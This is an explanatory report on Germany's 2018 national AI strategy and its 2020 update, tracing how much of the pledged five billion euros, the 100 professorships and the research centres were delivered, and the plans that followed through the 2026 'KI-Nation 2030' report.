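# Germany's national AI strategy of 2018 and 2020, and how the Bundestag checked its delivery

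## What the government promised in 2018 and 2020

Germany's national AI strategy (Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz) is the federal government's programme for research on artificial intelligence, its use in business and public administration, and the rules around it. The cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018 and pledged about three billion euros up to 2025. The cabinet adopted the 2020 update (Fortschreibung) on 2 December 2020, by which time the pledge had grown to five billion. Some of the promises in the two texts came with a number or a date, but many had neither.

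### Who decides, who pays and who checks

When the cabinet, made up of the chancellor and the federal ministers, adopts a strategy, it states a policy but does not make law or release money. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, votes on the budget, and the ministries spend it. Three lead ministries, those for research, economic affairs and labour, ran the AI strategy jointly. The Länder, the sixteen German states, are responsible for universities, and the constitution limits how the federal government can help pay for professors.

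Public money goes through four stages: it is pledged when the government announces it, allocated when it enters a budget, committed when it is tied to a particular project, and disbursed when it reaches the recipient. A pledge can stand for years while laboratories receive very little of the money.

Members of the Bundestag have several ways to find out which stage the money has reached. A parliamentary group can submit written questions, called a minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage), which the government answers in a printed paper. The Digital Committee handles digital policy. It was called Digital Agenda until 2021 and Digital Affairs until 2025, and is now called Digital Affairs and State Modernisation. Study commissions (Enquete-Kommissionen), made up of members and outside experts, report on broad subjects, and one on AI sat from 2018 to 2020. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof)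 audits federal spending and reports to the Bundestag.

### From the key points to the strategy

AI's share of federal funding for information technology fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2015 and 2017, according to iwd, the information service of the German Economic Institute.

On 18 July 2018 the cabinet adopted *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (German Federal Government, 2018), which drew on the 2017 recommendations of an expert forum on autonomous systems, a hearing with Chancellor Angela Merkel in May 2018 and preparatory work in the ministries. The German text (Bundesregierung, 2018) set two conditions that mattered later. Each ministry had to pay for its measures out of its own budget, within existing financial plans, and the government would support new AI chairs only as far as the Basic Law, the German constitution, allowed. A release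 on de.digital (2018), a government website on digital policy, mentioned additional professorships "together with the Länder" (federal states) but gave no number.

An online consultation of national associations, institutions and companies followed. The government reported on de.digital that the ministries took account of 109 comments and six specialist forums. One of the commenters, Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, welcomed the key points in September and said they had the right emphasis (Bitkom, 2018). Some participants feared that stricter regulation would hold back investment, while others wanted rules against opaque automated decisions.

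The economics minister, Peter Altmaier, presented the finished strategy to the cabinet on 15 November with the research minister, Anja Karliczek, and the labour minister, Hubertus Heil. He sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, for information (Bundesregierung, 2018). The Bundestag also received it for information, as paper 19/5880, and neither chamber had to approve it.

### Aims and fields of action

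The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) had three goals of equal rank. Germany and Europe were to become a leading centre for AI, AI was to serve the good of society, and the government would integrate AI into society through public dialogue and active policy. The strategy set out twelve fields of action under these goals: research, innovation competitions, transfer to business, start-ups, the world of work, training, public administration, data, regulation, standards, international networking and dialogue with society.

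The government limited itself to what it called "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems. Its definition was still broad, covering machine proofs, expert systems, pattern recognition with machine learning, robotics, and the analysis of language and images. Anyone who later counted AI projects or professors could therefore include a good deal of ordinary computer science and engineering.

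### Promises that can be checked

The following promises from 2018 carried a number or a date:

| Subject | What the government promised | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money | About €3 billion, including €500 million from the 2019 budget for 2019 and later years | 2018 to 2025 |
| Professorships | At least 100 additional ones for AI | No date |
| Research centres | A national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs | No date |
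| Smaller firms | Contact between "AI trainers" and at least 1,000 companies a year; at least 20 trainers | Yearly; trainers in 2019 |
| Start-ups from universities | Twice the previous budget for the EXIST funding programme | 2019 |
| Venture capital | €200 million a year from KfW Capital, an arm of the state development bank, for venture capital and venture debt funds | 2020 |
| Environment | 50 flagship applications | No date |
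| The strategy itself | A further development of the text | Beginning of 2020 |

Only part of the three billion euros was new money. Besides the 500 million, the Federal Government counted a "certain fraction" of the planned growth in research spending toward the total, but did not specify how much. Some measures were already under way, and their costs were in the existing financial plan. Readers cannot work out from the text how much the government would have spent on AI without the strategy.

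The government wrote in the strategy that it "want[ed] to create" the professorships and would explore a programme with the Länder. In February 2019, however, Karliczek told the Bundestag without reservation that the government was setting up 100 new AI professorships (Bundesregierung, 2019). The strategy had no definition of an AI professorship and no count of existing ones. An estimate came only in 2019, when the governing CDU/CSU's parliamentary group (2019) cited figures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) of 126 AI professorships at universities and 29 at universities of applied sciences. Adding 100 to those 155 posts would be an increase of almost two thirds.

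The strategy's AI competence centres, which are university and research centres funded by the federal government, are called "Centres of Excellence" in the official English translation. Existing centres counted towards the target of twelve, as did application hubs, which are meant to bring research into companies. The government could therefore meet the target while founding far fewer than twelve research centres.

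The promises to smaller firms and start-ups are easier to check but are weaker measures of progress on AI. A trainer's visit counted as a contact whether or not the company went on to use AI. EXIST and KfW Capital were open to every technology, so both could meet their targets without any additional AI companies.

In a few cases, the government promised a specific product instead of a number. One was an online map of AI applications, which the research and economics ministries launched at the 2018 Digital Summit, according to the government's interim report (Bundesregierung 2019). Another was a roadmap for technical standards, which the German standards bodies presented at the 2020 summit.

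### Statements of intent

Much of the rest consisted of promises to "examine", "consider" or "explore" measures. A ministry could keep such a promise even if it then decided against the measure. The government was considering a joint European subsidy project for AI under EU state-aid rules. It would examine ways of auditing AI for use in companies, and it was exploring a separate law on employees' data.

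The largest ambitions were also hard to test. The government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a "globally recognised quality mark", but did not say who would have to recognise it or by when. It also wanted Germany to become a world leader in AI research, without choosing a ranking or indicator to measure this.

### The money that others were to add

The government expected private and state money to multiply the federal sum, but it gave three different accounts of how much. In the strategy, it wrote that a leverage effect on business, science and the Länder would mean the total was "at least doubled". That makes at least six billion euros, half of it from others.

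The Bundesregierung's *AI*, a web page on the strategy's adoption, described the effect differently. It said private investors would match the federal money, adding "an additional six billion euros" by 2025. The arithmetic is wrong, since an equal match would add three billion and bring the total to six. Merkel went further, and the Gulf Times reported that she expected the Länder to add their own money and private investment to be at least double all the public money. That would have brought the total to at least nine billion.

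None of these figures was binding. The cabinet could not commit the budgets of the Länder or companies, and when it adopted the strategy, it had only announced talks with both. It also did not say how it would distinguish investment prompted by the strategy from investment companies would have made anyway. The government's promise is best read as the federal three billion, with the multiplier as a hope.

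### What the 2020 update changed

The government had planned to revise the strategy at the beginning of 2020. That spring, it said it still intended to do so in an answer to members' questions published by the Bundestag. The cabinet did not adopt the update until December, by which time the pandemic had changed both the budget and the priorities.

The extra money came from the stimulus programme that the leaders of the governing parties agreed on 3 June 2020. The Koalitionsausschuss' *Corona-Folgen bekämpfen, Wohlstand sichern, Zukunftsfähigkeit stärken* (2020) combined short-term measures against the recession, such as a temporary cut in value-added tax, with a Future Package (Zukunftspaket) of more than 50 billion euros for technology, climate and health. In a podcast published by the Bundesregierung (2020) three days later, Merkel said that the short-term measures had to take effect in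 2020 and 2021, while the Future Package would run for longer. The Future Package included two billion euros for AI, on top of the three billion already planned.

When the cabinet adopted the update six months later, it had not settled how to divide this money. The German Federal Government (2020) wrote that an overall concept for the two billion was still "in the process of being drafted". It added that any further needs would require full and permanent counter-financing, which in practice meant savings elsewhere. A large part of the five billion pledged therefore had no spending plan yet.

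The update replaced the twelve fields of action with five priority areas:

- **Minds:** the training and recruitment of specialists, including the professorships.
- **Research:** the competence centres, computing capacity and international cooperation.
- **Transfer and application:** the use of AI in companies, health care and public administration.
- **Regulatory framework:** safety, standards and the coming European rules.
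- **Society:** public understanding and projects for the common good.

All of the plans shared three concerns. The first was the pandemic, for which the government planned research on forecasting epidemics and a competition for AI to combat epidemic crises. The second was sustainability, which it gave more weight through a hub for AI in recycling and studies of how much energy AI consumes. The third was international networking, above all within Europe.

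In 2020 the government focused far more on computing capacity than it had in 2018. It wanted to speed up the expansion to exascale of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three largest computing centres. An exascale machine performs a billion billion operations a second. The government also planned a network of high-performance computers for universities, and it listed new supercomputers among the first uses for the extra two billion euros.

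The government reaffirmed its goal of 100 professorships but now described it as "providing funding" for them, which left the appointments to the universities. It counted six existing competence centres: the DFKI and five at universities in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/St. Augustin, Munich and Tübingen. Together with planned application hubs, these were to form the network of at least twelve. The update repeated none of the other 2018 figures. It praised the AI trainers and the environmental flagship projects and promised to expand both, without giving new figures, and it omitted the multiplier.

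It did contain one starting figure for the economy. In a survey for the economics ministry, only about six per cent of companies used AI in 2019. Products and services with AI brought in almost 60 billion euros that year, about one per cent of all companies' turnover. Firms failed to fill 43 per cent of their vacancies for AI specialists. The survey was the first of its kind, so there is no comparable figure for 2018, when the strategy began.

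### Bitkom's objections and the government's monitoring

Just before the government adopted the strategy in November 2018, Bitkom (2018) called the three billion euros far too little for a technology that the government itself considered so important. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, put the funding at 500 million euros a year, but spread over the eight calendar years from 2018 to 2025 it comes to only 375 million a year. Berg also warned that billions for research would achieve nothing if regulation then kept companies from using the results.

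He praised the professorships as a strong signal. Bitkom had earlier asked for at least 40 additional chairs, according to a minor interpellation printed by the Bundestag, and the government had offered more than twice as many. Three months later, Bitkom pressed the government to fill at least 20 of the new posts before the end of 2019.

In December 2020 the criticism was instead that the update lacked clear priorities and that its many projects lacked targets (Bitkom, 2020). Bitkom argued that without targets, nobody could later measure success or correct the course. It represents companies that stood to gain from a larger programme, so its verdict on the money calls for some caution. Its point about targets does not depend on that interest, and the update's text supports it. The annex lists more than eighty next steps, none with a sum of money attached and hardly any with a date.

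In 2018 the government promised to monitor AI by surveying its spread in companies at regular intervals and setting up an observatory for AI in work and society. In its 2020 update, the government reported that it was compiling indicators to "align and evaluate" its measures. The indicators covered the use of AI in the economy, AI in higher education, scientific publications and public attitudes. The observatory was to publish its first indicators in 2021.

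These indicators are useful, but they describe the state of AI in Germany, which depends on much besides federal policy. If the share of companies using AI rose from six per cent to twelve, either the strategy or cheaper software might have caused the rise. The government had not set a target for that share. Its indicators also left out the euros disbursed and the professors appointed, the two figures that would have shown most directly whether it was keeping its promises. As a remedy, Bitkom proposed another update in the next parliamentary term.

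## What was delivered: money, professorships and research centres

The government's indicators did not cover how much money it had paid out or how many professors had been appointed, so the best evidence on both comes from its answers to questions in the Bundestag. The fullest account of the money dates from March 2024, when the CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, asked how much of the five billion euros the government had paid out.

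### The five billion euros in March 2024

In printed paper 20/10712, the Bundesregierung (2024) put the money allocated so far at 3.5 billion euros. This included 500 million from each of the federal budgets of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the other two billion came from the Future Package. About 1.97 billion of this had reached its recipients, and the ministries had committed just over 1.04 billion more.

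| Stage in March 2024 | Billion euros | Share of the pledge | Share of the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbursed | 1.97 | 39% | 56% |
| Committed but not yet disbursed | 1.04 | 21% | 30% |
| Allocated but not yet committed | 0.49 | 10% | 14% |
| Pledged but not allocated | 1.50 | 30% | – |
| Total | 5.00 | 100% | 100% (of 3.5) |

Ministries usually pay research grants in instalments over several years, so some gap between committed and disbursed money is normal. Committed and disbursed money together made up 86% of the allocation. The bigger shortfall arose earlier, because 1.5 billion euros had not been budgeted as extra money for AI.

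That sum is half of the three billion promised in 2018. The yearly tranches stopped after 2021, and three more of the same size would have closed the gap. Some of the missing money may be in the ministries' ordinary budgets, because in 2018 the government had counted part of the planned growth in research spending towards its three billion, and in 2024 it described the 3.5 billion as "additional" funds. But the CDU/CSU had asked about all five billion, and the government accounted for 3.5 billion without explaining what had happened to the rest.

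### The end of 2024 and the 2025 deadline

The Expert Commission on Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, gave a later total in the AI chapter of its 2026 yearly report, *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa*. EFI put the strategy's budget at around five billion euros and found that only 2.8 billion had gone into specific projects by the end of 2024. That is 56% of the pledge, or 80% of the 3.5 billion the government had said it allocated.

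EFI wrote that the money had been "used", which could mean committed or disbursed. Disbursed is more likely, since disbursements and commitments together had already passed three billion in March. EFI's figure may also be partly an estimate. In February 2024 the government said it had committed 836 million euros to AI projects for that year. Adding this to the 1.97 billion gives 2.8 billion, although the match could be a coincidence.

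On either reading, the government was far from its goal. To reach five billion by the end of 2025, it would have had to spend 2.2 billion in a single year, more than two and a half times what it had committed for 2024. It needed to spend only another 700 million to use up the 3.5 billion.

### Other totals, and why they do not add up

Several other sums for federal AI spending are in circulation, and they overlap with the figures above. In printed paper 20/10348, the Bundesregierung told the right-wing AfD's parliamentary group in February 2024 that it had "invested" 1.54 billion euros in AI in the budget years 2022 and 2023. It broke down this sum, and the commitments for 2024, as far as it could assign them:

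| Purpose | 2022 and 2023, invested (million euros) | 2024, committed (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 730 | 336 |
| Start-ups and smaller firms | 209 | 53 |
| Infrastructure | 182 | 61 |
| Professorships | 28 | 26 |
| Not clearly assignable | 391 | 360 |
| Total | 1,540 | 836 |

The period covered by the 1.97 billion euros includes 2022 and 2023, so adding the two sums counts much of the money twice. Subtracting one from the other is also unreliable, because it would leave only 430 million euros for the strategy's first years, up to the end of 2021. Either the strategy started very slowly, or the 1.54 billion includes AI spending from outside the strategy's additional funds. The government did not define "invested", so it is impossible to tell which.

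The research ministry's 1.6 billion euros was its own planned spending for the legislative term from 2021 to 2025, which it publicised with its AI Action Plan of 2023. Part of that money was spent in 2022 and 2023. The 1.28 billion euros cited by the German AI Association is a running total as of May 2023, and any strategy money in it is also included in the government's larger total from ten months later.

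The coalition that took office in 2021 had promised to strengthen investment in AI "measurably". By the government's calculation, AI accounted for 0.19% of the federal budget in 2023 and about 0.18% in 2024, although the 2024 figure covered only the money committed by February. The government also told the AfD that it had no overall picture of private investment in AI, whether made or planned. It therefore could not check its 2018 expectation that others would at least double the federal money.

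### Counting the professorships

The government aimed to add at least 100 AI professorships to the existing ones, which the DFKI had put at 155 in 2019. Some would be Humboldt professorships, a prize for leading researchers from abroad. Others would come from the competence centres and the federal tenure-track programme, which pays for junior professorships that become permanent if the holder passes a review.

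The Bundesregierung (2025) told the Greens in December 2025 that universities had filled 20 Humboldt professorships for AI from 2020 to 2024. These cost about 45 million euros up to 2025, and the research ministry plans to pay about 40 million more in prize money from 2026 to 2031. The total is a little over four million euros per professor, or less if more appointments follow. The prize is also open to German researchers returning from abroad.

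This one programme delivered a fifth of the promised 100 posts. In an answer to the CDU/CSU in the 2021–2025 legislative term, the government said that the research ministry had supported the creation of 150 additional AI professorships in total. The answer is reported in Regensburger Nachrichten's news article *KI in Schulen*. On its face, that total exceeds the target by half.

The 150 professorships are posts that the ministry helped to create, regardless of programme, and most likely include the original 100. The figure does not show how many of the posts were filled at the time, or in which years universities filled them. It is also not based on an agreed definition of an AI professorship, and universities might well have created some of the posts without any AI strategy.

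The federal government seems to have covered only part of the cost of the professorships, at least under the budget heading for them. It assigned 28 million euros to them for 2022 and 2023, or 14 million a year. Spread over 150 posts, this is about 93,000 euros per post per year, which would hardly pay for a professor with staff and equipment. The rest must have come from other budget headings, such as research, or from the Länder.

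Besides funding professorships, the government is trying to attract researchers by spending about 25 million euros from 2021 to 2027 on three graduate schools in AI, the Konrad Zuse Schools. They had supported 420 master's and doctoral students by late 2025, and 58% of those supported in 2024 were foreign citizens. A smaller programme introduced 537 young researchers working abroad to German institutions, and at least 23 later took up longer-term posts in Germany. The government has no data on how many AI experts trained in Germany leave the country, so it cannot tell whether these gains outweigh the losses.

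### What "additional" means when the Länder run the universities

The federal government can fund a professorship but cannot create one on its own, because universities choose the candidates and the professors normally work for the Land or its university. When the federal funding ends, the Land or the university must pay the salary. A post is a lasting addition only if the university keeps it after that point and has not cut another post to make room for it.

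The federal government wants to fund 1,000 professorships in all subjects through its tenure-track programme. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) criticised the programme in *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), a report on the research ministry's budget that it sent to the Bundestag's Budget Committee in September 2025. The auditors objected that the ministry had given money to universities that already had tenure-track posts. The ministry replied that it paid only for additional ones.

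The auditors also noted that few tenure-track professorships had been created without federal funding. This partly supports the ministry, since it suggests that many of the funded posts would not otherwise exist. The auditors concluded instead that the new career path had not become established, and that the Länder and universities should pay for it themselves in future. They warned more generally that lasting federal support might lead the Länder to freeze or even cut their basic funding for universities. The number of AI professorships would then rise without an increase in the total number of professors.

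### The competence centres

The AI competence centres are the most durable result of the strategy's spending on research. Besides the DFKI, the government counted five university centres in 2020:

- **BIFOLD**, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data
- **ScaDS.AI**, the Center for Scalable Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence in Dresden and Leipzig
- **The Lamarr Institute** for machine learning and AI in Dortmund and Sankt Augustin
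- **MCML**, the Munich Center for Machine Learning
- **The Tübingen AI Center**

The five centres began with project funding, which ends on a fixed date. In 2022 the federal government moved them to institutional funding, which is continuing support for the centres themselves. This lets them plan beyond the next grant and offer longer contracts, although the Bundestag still votes on the money every year. The research ministry budgets 50 million euros a year for the five centres together. The Länder that host them are supposed to provide half of the funding.

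The five centres account for about 0.6% of the 8.1 billion euros that the ministry planned to spend on research institutions of all kinds in 2026. Together with the DFKI, they make up only half of the promised network of at least twelve; application hubs were to provide the rest. The strategy's main achievement for research centres was to secure those that already existed in 2020.

### What the auditors criticised

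In an audit completed in November 2024, the Federal Court of Audit examined how the ministry funds the centres, but did not judge their research. It objected mainly to their structure, in which none of the five is a separate legal entity. The federal money goes to a coordinating university, which passes some of it on to partner universities and institutes as project funding. Different rules therefore apply to different parts of the same centre, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for what.

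The law required the ministry to examine whether this was an economical way to fund the centres. The ministry did so only after concluding the agreement with the Länder, and it left out some possible alternatives. The auditors doubted that the funding model was the cheapest available, or flexible enough to take in new partners.

They also found that nobody had a full overview of a centre's staff and their pay. The employees work for the Länder at their universities, and the Länder budgets do not list the centres' posts separately. The Bundesrechnungshof asked the ministry to insist on separate listings. Their absence also makes it harder to find the federally funded professorships at the centres and to check whether they are additional.

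The Länder provide part of their half of the funding in kind, for example by counting staff costs. The auditors' last criticism was that they could not always tell whether a Land was contributing anything extra or merely counting people it already employed. They called on the ministry to make all spending visible and to examine whether the model and the centres were working. The ministry rejected most of the report's criticisms.

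### Outside assessments

The government also asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to take stock of AI in Germany, compare it with other countries and recommend changes. The OECD completed this review in 2024. The review was useful as an international comparison, but the ministries responsible for the strategy were involved in it. The government told the CDU/CSU in March 2024 that these ministries were working closely with the OECD on the strategy.

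In February 2024 the government told the AfD that Germany and Europe were in a "very good position" to help shape the further development of AI, and pointed to Germany's place among the top five countries for AI publications. That same year, however, EFI found that Germany and the EU were outside the world's leading group and risked falling further behind, according to *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by EFI.

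EFI returned to the subject in the report that it handed to Chancellor Friedrich Merz on 11 February 2026. The title of the accompanying press release, EFI's *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), means that AI must be put to use. The chapter on AI compares Germany with other countries on several measures:

| Measure | Germany | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 14,415 | Fifth worldwide, first in the EU |
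| International AI patent applications, 2020–2022 | 1,709 | Behind the US, China, Japan and South Korea; first in the EU |
| Notable AI models, 2023–2025 | 9 | Second in the EU, after France with 11 |
| AI companies, February 2025 | 1,980 | Seventh worldwide, first in the EU |
| Firms with at least ten employees that use AI, 2025 | 26.0% | Eighth in the EU |

EFI concluded that Germany and the EU were strong in research, middling in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products. Most of Germany's notable models came from research institutions, often with American partners. Research also received 64% of the federal spending in 2022 and 2023 that the government could assign to a purpose. Across the economy, research and development made up 49% of AI-related spending in Germany in 2023, compared with 29% in the United States. Total AI-related spending was 0.53%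 of economic output in Germany, 0.75% in the EU and 1.22% in the United States.

The 2020 update made computing capacity a priority, with mixed results. The supercomputing centre at Jülich now has a capacity equal to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure for AI computing. A comparable centre in Bologna has the equivalent of roughly 6,000. But most of Germany's AI computing capacity is in public hands, and EU state-aid rules let companies use it only for early-stage work, before they compete in the market. In 2024 the government conceded that companies had too little capacity for large AI models. It also rejected the German AI Association's plan for a national AI computing centre, saying it was unsuitable and that there was no money for it.

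The share of German firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 11.6% in 2023 to 26.0% in 2025, according to figures cited by EFI from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2025 the share was 57.0% among large firms and 23.1% among those with 10 to 49 employees. Germany was ahead of the EU average in every size class but well behind Denmark, at 42.0%. The government's figure of 6% for 2019 came from a different survey, so it is not comparable with these. Eurostat also counts a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot the same as one that runs its production with AI.

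The growth coincided with the spread of generative AI, which companies could buy from American providers without help from the strategy. The federal money's contribution to the growth is unknown, and EFI found no reliable evaluation of the funding's effect.

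## The plans that followed, from the Digital Strategy of 2022 to 2026

Bitkom had asked for another update of the AI strategy in the parliamentary term that began in 2021. The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that took office that year began with a plan for all digital policy. Four more plans had followed by the end of 2026. Three were specific to AI, but none was a new version of the AI strategy.

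| Plan | Date | Who led it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Strategy | August 2022 | Ministry for digital affairs and transport | All digital policy |
| AI Action Plan | November 2023 | Research ministry | That ministry's own work on AI |
| Hightech Agenda | July 2025 | Research ministry | Six key technologies, including AI |
| AI roadmap | May 2026 | Several ministries | AI milestones under the Hightech Agenda |
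| *Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030* | November 2026 | Digital ministry | AI targets and measures across the government |

### The Digital Strategy of 2022

The cabinet adopted the Digital Strategy (Digitalstrategie) on 31 August 2022. Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, coordinated it. The strategy had three fields of action: a connected and digitally sovereign society, an innovative economy and research system, and a digital state. AI came mainly under the second, as one of several key technologies.

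The ministries chose 18 flagship projects. They also planned three "lever projects" on which much of the rest depended: fast networks and usable data, common technical standards, and digital identities with modern public registers.

The government set targets for 2025 and invited the public to judge it by them. Half of all households and businesses were to have a fibre connection, 80% of people with statutory health insurance were to have an electronic patient record, and Germany was to reach the top ten of the EU's index of digital progress. Anyone could check these targets, but they had little to do with AI and did not cover the professorships or research centres promised in 2018.

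An advisory board of outside experts followed the flagship projects and questioned the ministries about them. This was closer supervision than the AI strategy had received, but the board focused mainly on the new projects rather than the older promises on AI.

The main criticism of the Digital Strategy was that it came without the additional budget for digital policy that the governing parties had announced in their 2021 coalition agreement. Each ministry had to pay for its own projects, as it had under the AI strategy's key points of 2018. Wissing could coordinate the other ministries, but he had no money to start projects they did not want or to rescue ones they had dropped.

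### The AI Action Plan and the revision that did not come

In November 2023 the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, published an AI Action Plan. It covered eleven fields, including research, skills, computing capacity and transfer to companies. Her ministry listed 50 measures already running and promised at least 20 more.

She presented the plan as her ministry's contribution to the AI strategy and as a first step towards a revised strategy for the whole government. The plan could not bind the other two lead ministries.

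The cabinet does not appear to have adopted a revision before the coalition broke up in November 2024. The OECD's review of German AI policy that year still described the 2018 strategy and its 2020 update as the national strategy. The first recommendation in Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), published after the change of government, was to put more money into the national AI strategy and add a strategy for using AI. Members of the Bundestag had also asked the government about the missing revision.

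The 2020 update therefore remained the latest version of the AI strategy as the 2025 deadline for the five billion euros approached. The cabinet had adopted it two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the update contained no plan for generative AI in companies, schools or public offices.

### The Hightech Agenda of 2025

A coalition of CDU/CSU and Social Democrats took office in May 2025 under Friedrich Merz. In their coalition agreement, the parties declared that Germany should be an "AI nation". The new government set up a separate digital ministry, led by Karsten Wildberger.

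On 30 July 2025 the cabinet adopted the Hightech Agenda, which prioritises six technologies: AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. In a statement to the Bundestag, the Bundesregierung (2026) called it a "radical new start". The government argued that earlier research strategies had provided a broad framework, while this one would concentrate on a few priorities and on results. Most of the money was to come from two special funds outside the core budget, one for infrastructure and climate neutrality and one for climate and transformation.

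The government planned a roadmap for each of the six technologies, with interim goals and indicators that it could adjust. Ministries, the Länder, researchers and companies were to write the roadmaps together. They held 26 meetings between January and April 2026, according to *German government publishes technology roadmaps for six key technologies*. The government intends to review the process for the first time in spring 2027.

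### The AI roadmap of May 2026

The AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has 25 milestones under four goals: economic value from AI, capacity, innovation and health care. Every milestone has a year and all but one have at least one federal ministry among the bodies responsible, which is a clear improvement on the 2020 update and its undated next steps. The exception is the milestone on laboratories for the most capable models, which lies with SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Fewer than a third have a numerical target. The more concrete milestones include these:

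| By | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2027 | New supercomputers in Munich and Stuttgart; access to a powerful general-purpose AI model |
| 2028 | A very large AI computing centre (an EU "AI gigafactory") in operation; at least three European laboratories for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models; 100 examples of transfer into practice |
| 2029 | AI in the core processes of more than 50% of small and medium-sized manufacturers; at least three AI systems for specific fields |
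| 2030 | 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025; at least four times the computing capacity for AI |

Some promises from the AI strategy return in a form that is easier to test. The two supercomputers belong to the Gauss Centre, whose expansion the government had wanted to speed up in 2020. "AI made in Germany", the quality mark of 2018, now appears under a milestone on industrial AI, which the government wants to track by market share. None of the 25 milestones concerns the number of professorships, and the leading AI research centres appear only as partners in developing models.

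A few indicators are looser than the milestones they are meant to measure. The milestone for manufacturers is about AI in core processes, but the indicator is the share of small and medium-sized firms that use AI. A firm that uses a chatbot only to write letters could count towards that share. The figure for start-ups, a fourfold increase to 4,000, implies about 1,000 in 2025, whereas EFI counted 1,980 AI companies in Germany that February. The government was presumably using a narrower definition, and it will have to use the same one in 2030 for the comparison to be valid.

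In a footnote, the government makes all federal measures in the roadmap subject to available money and to constitutional limits on what it can fund. The cabinet had set much the same two conditions for the AI strategy in its key points of July 2018.

### Measuring the 10% target

The Hightech Agenda's most ambitious AI target is for 10% of Germany's economic output to be "AI-based" by 2030. Output is well over four trillion euros a year, so the target amounts to more than 400 billion euros a year.

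The wording does not define what counts as AI-based, and the result depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a manufacturer adds 100 million euros of value a year and saves two million by using AI to predict when its machines need repair. A statistician could count only the two million, or the whole 100 million because the firm could no longer produce in the same way without AI. If only products that contain AI counted, this manufacturer would contribute nothing.

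With the same economy, the government could reach the 10% target or miss it by a wide margin, depending on what counts. Germany would very probably have passed 10% already if the output of every firm that uses AI counted, since 57% of large firms used AI in 2025, but 10% in 2030 would be an extraordinary result if only the additional value counted.

The roadmap has eight milestones under this target, but none measures the share itself. The ministries plan to count test centres, products, start-ups and AI-based public services, among other things. They describe these indicators as first examples, so they may still add a better measure.

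The closest available baseline is the economics ministry's survey for 2019, in which products and services with AI brought in about 1% of all companies' turnover. Turnover differs from economic output because it counts a component once when the supplier sells it and again in the price of the finished machine. To test the 10% target, the government would have to choose a definition, survey companies on that basis and repeat the survey in 2030.

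### The task force of July 2026

A year after the Hightech Agenda, the government set up an AI task force. Its first job was to list the government's own AI measures, according to the news report *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026). Nearly eight years after adopting the AI strategy, the government evidently had no complete and current list of its ministries' AI work.

That report attributes the decision to the Chancellery. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026), the National Security Council, a government committee that the chancellor chairs, set up the task force. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, responsibility for AI is closer to the chancellor than it was under the AI strategy's three lead ministries.

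The task force began work on 2 July under Markus Richter, a state secretary in the digital ministry. Six working groups within the government drafted the goals, and in October the ministries agreed on a joint report. Wildberger presented it at the Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November.

### Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030

The 39-page report, *Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030* ("Germany as an AI nation 2030"), contains 18 key measures on society, safety, the use of AI, infrastructure, frontier AI and skilled people. Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a critical post on an IT blog, gives the fullest account of the report's contents and counts 46 indicators, some without a target value.

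In the report, the government admitted that it had lacked a shared understanding of what an "AI nation" was. It now defined one as a place where talent, capital, research, computing capacity and enterprise come together to produce growth, security and social progress. The numerical targets are more useful than this definition:

| Target for 2030 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| At least 80% of large companies use AI | 57.0% in 2025 |
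| At least 55% of small and medium-sized companies use AI | 23.1% of firms with 10 to 49 employees in 2025 |
| At least 10% of economic output is AI-based | Same target as in the Hightech Agenda |
| Three times as many AI start-ups | Four times as many in the May roadmap |
| Four times the AI data centre capacity of 2025 | Same increase as in the May roadmap |
| Germany takes part in at least three European frontier AI laboratories | At least three such laboratories by 2028 in the May roadmap |
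| At least 90% of federal authorities use an AI application | No figure in the May roadmap |
| At least 80% of the population use AI in everyday life | No figure in the May roadmap |

The targets for companies are new, since the AI strategy had none. They are demanding, at least for small firms, whose share would have to more than double in five years. The target for federal authorities is much easier to meet, since a single application is enough. Within six months, the target for start-ups fell from a fourfold to a threefold increase.

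For AI models, the government chose an approach with four tracks:

- **Access to the best models.** Germany secures reliable access to the most capable models in the world, which in practice are mostly American.
- **A fallback.** European companies and partners in friendly countries develop capable models of their own. The government wants to work more closely with France and Canada, among others.
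- **Specialised models.** German companies build AI for industries in which they have data and expertise that others lack.
- **New approaches.** Researchers look for different designs of AI models and chips that might let Germany skip a stage of development.

These tracks compete for money and researchers, and the cheapest is to keep buying from American companies. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin non-profit Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, warned that the European tracks could end up disguising continued dependence. The budget will show whether the government intends to pursue the European tracks.

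### Old measures without new money

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie objected more broadly that the government had relabelled much of what it already planned. Its examples included European subsidy projects, shared industrial data spaces, AI gigafactories and easier immigration for skilled workers. The government had also already announced an AI safety institute, though the ministries now jointly backed its expansion. It said the genuinely new projects lacked financial or regulatory substance, "at least for now".

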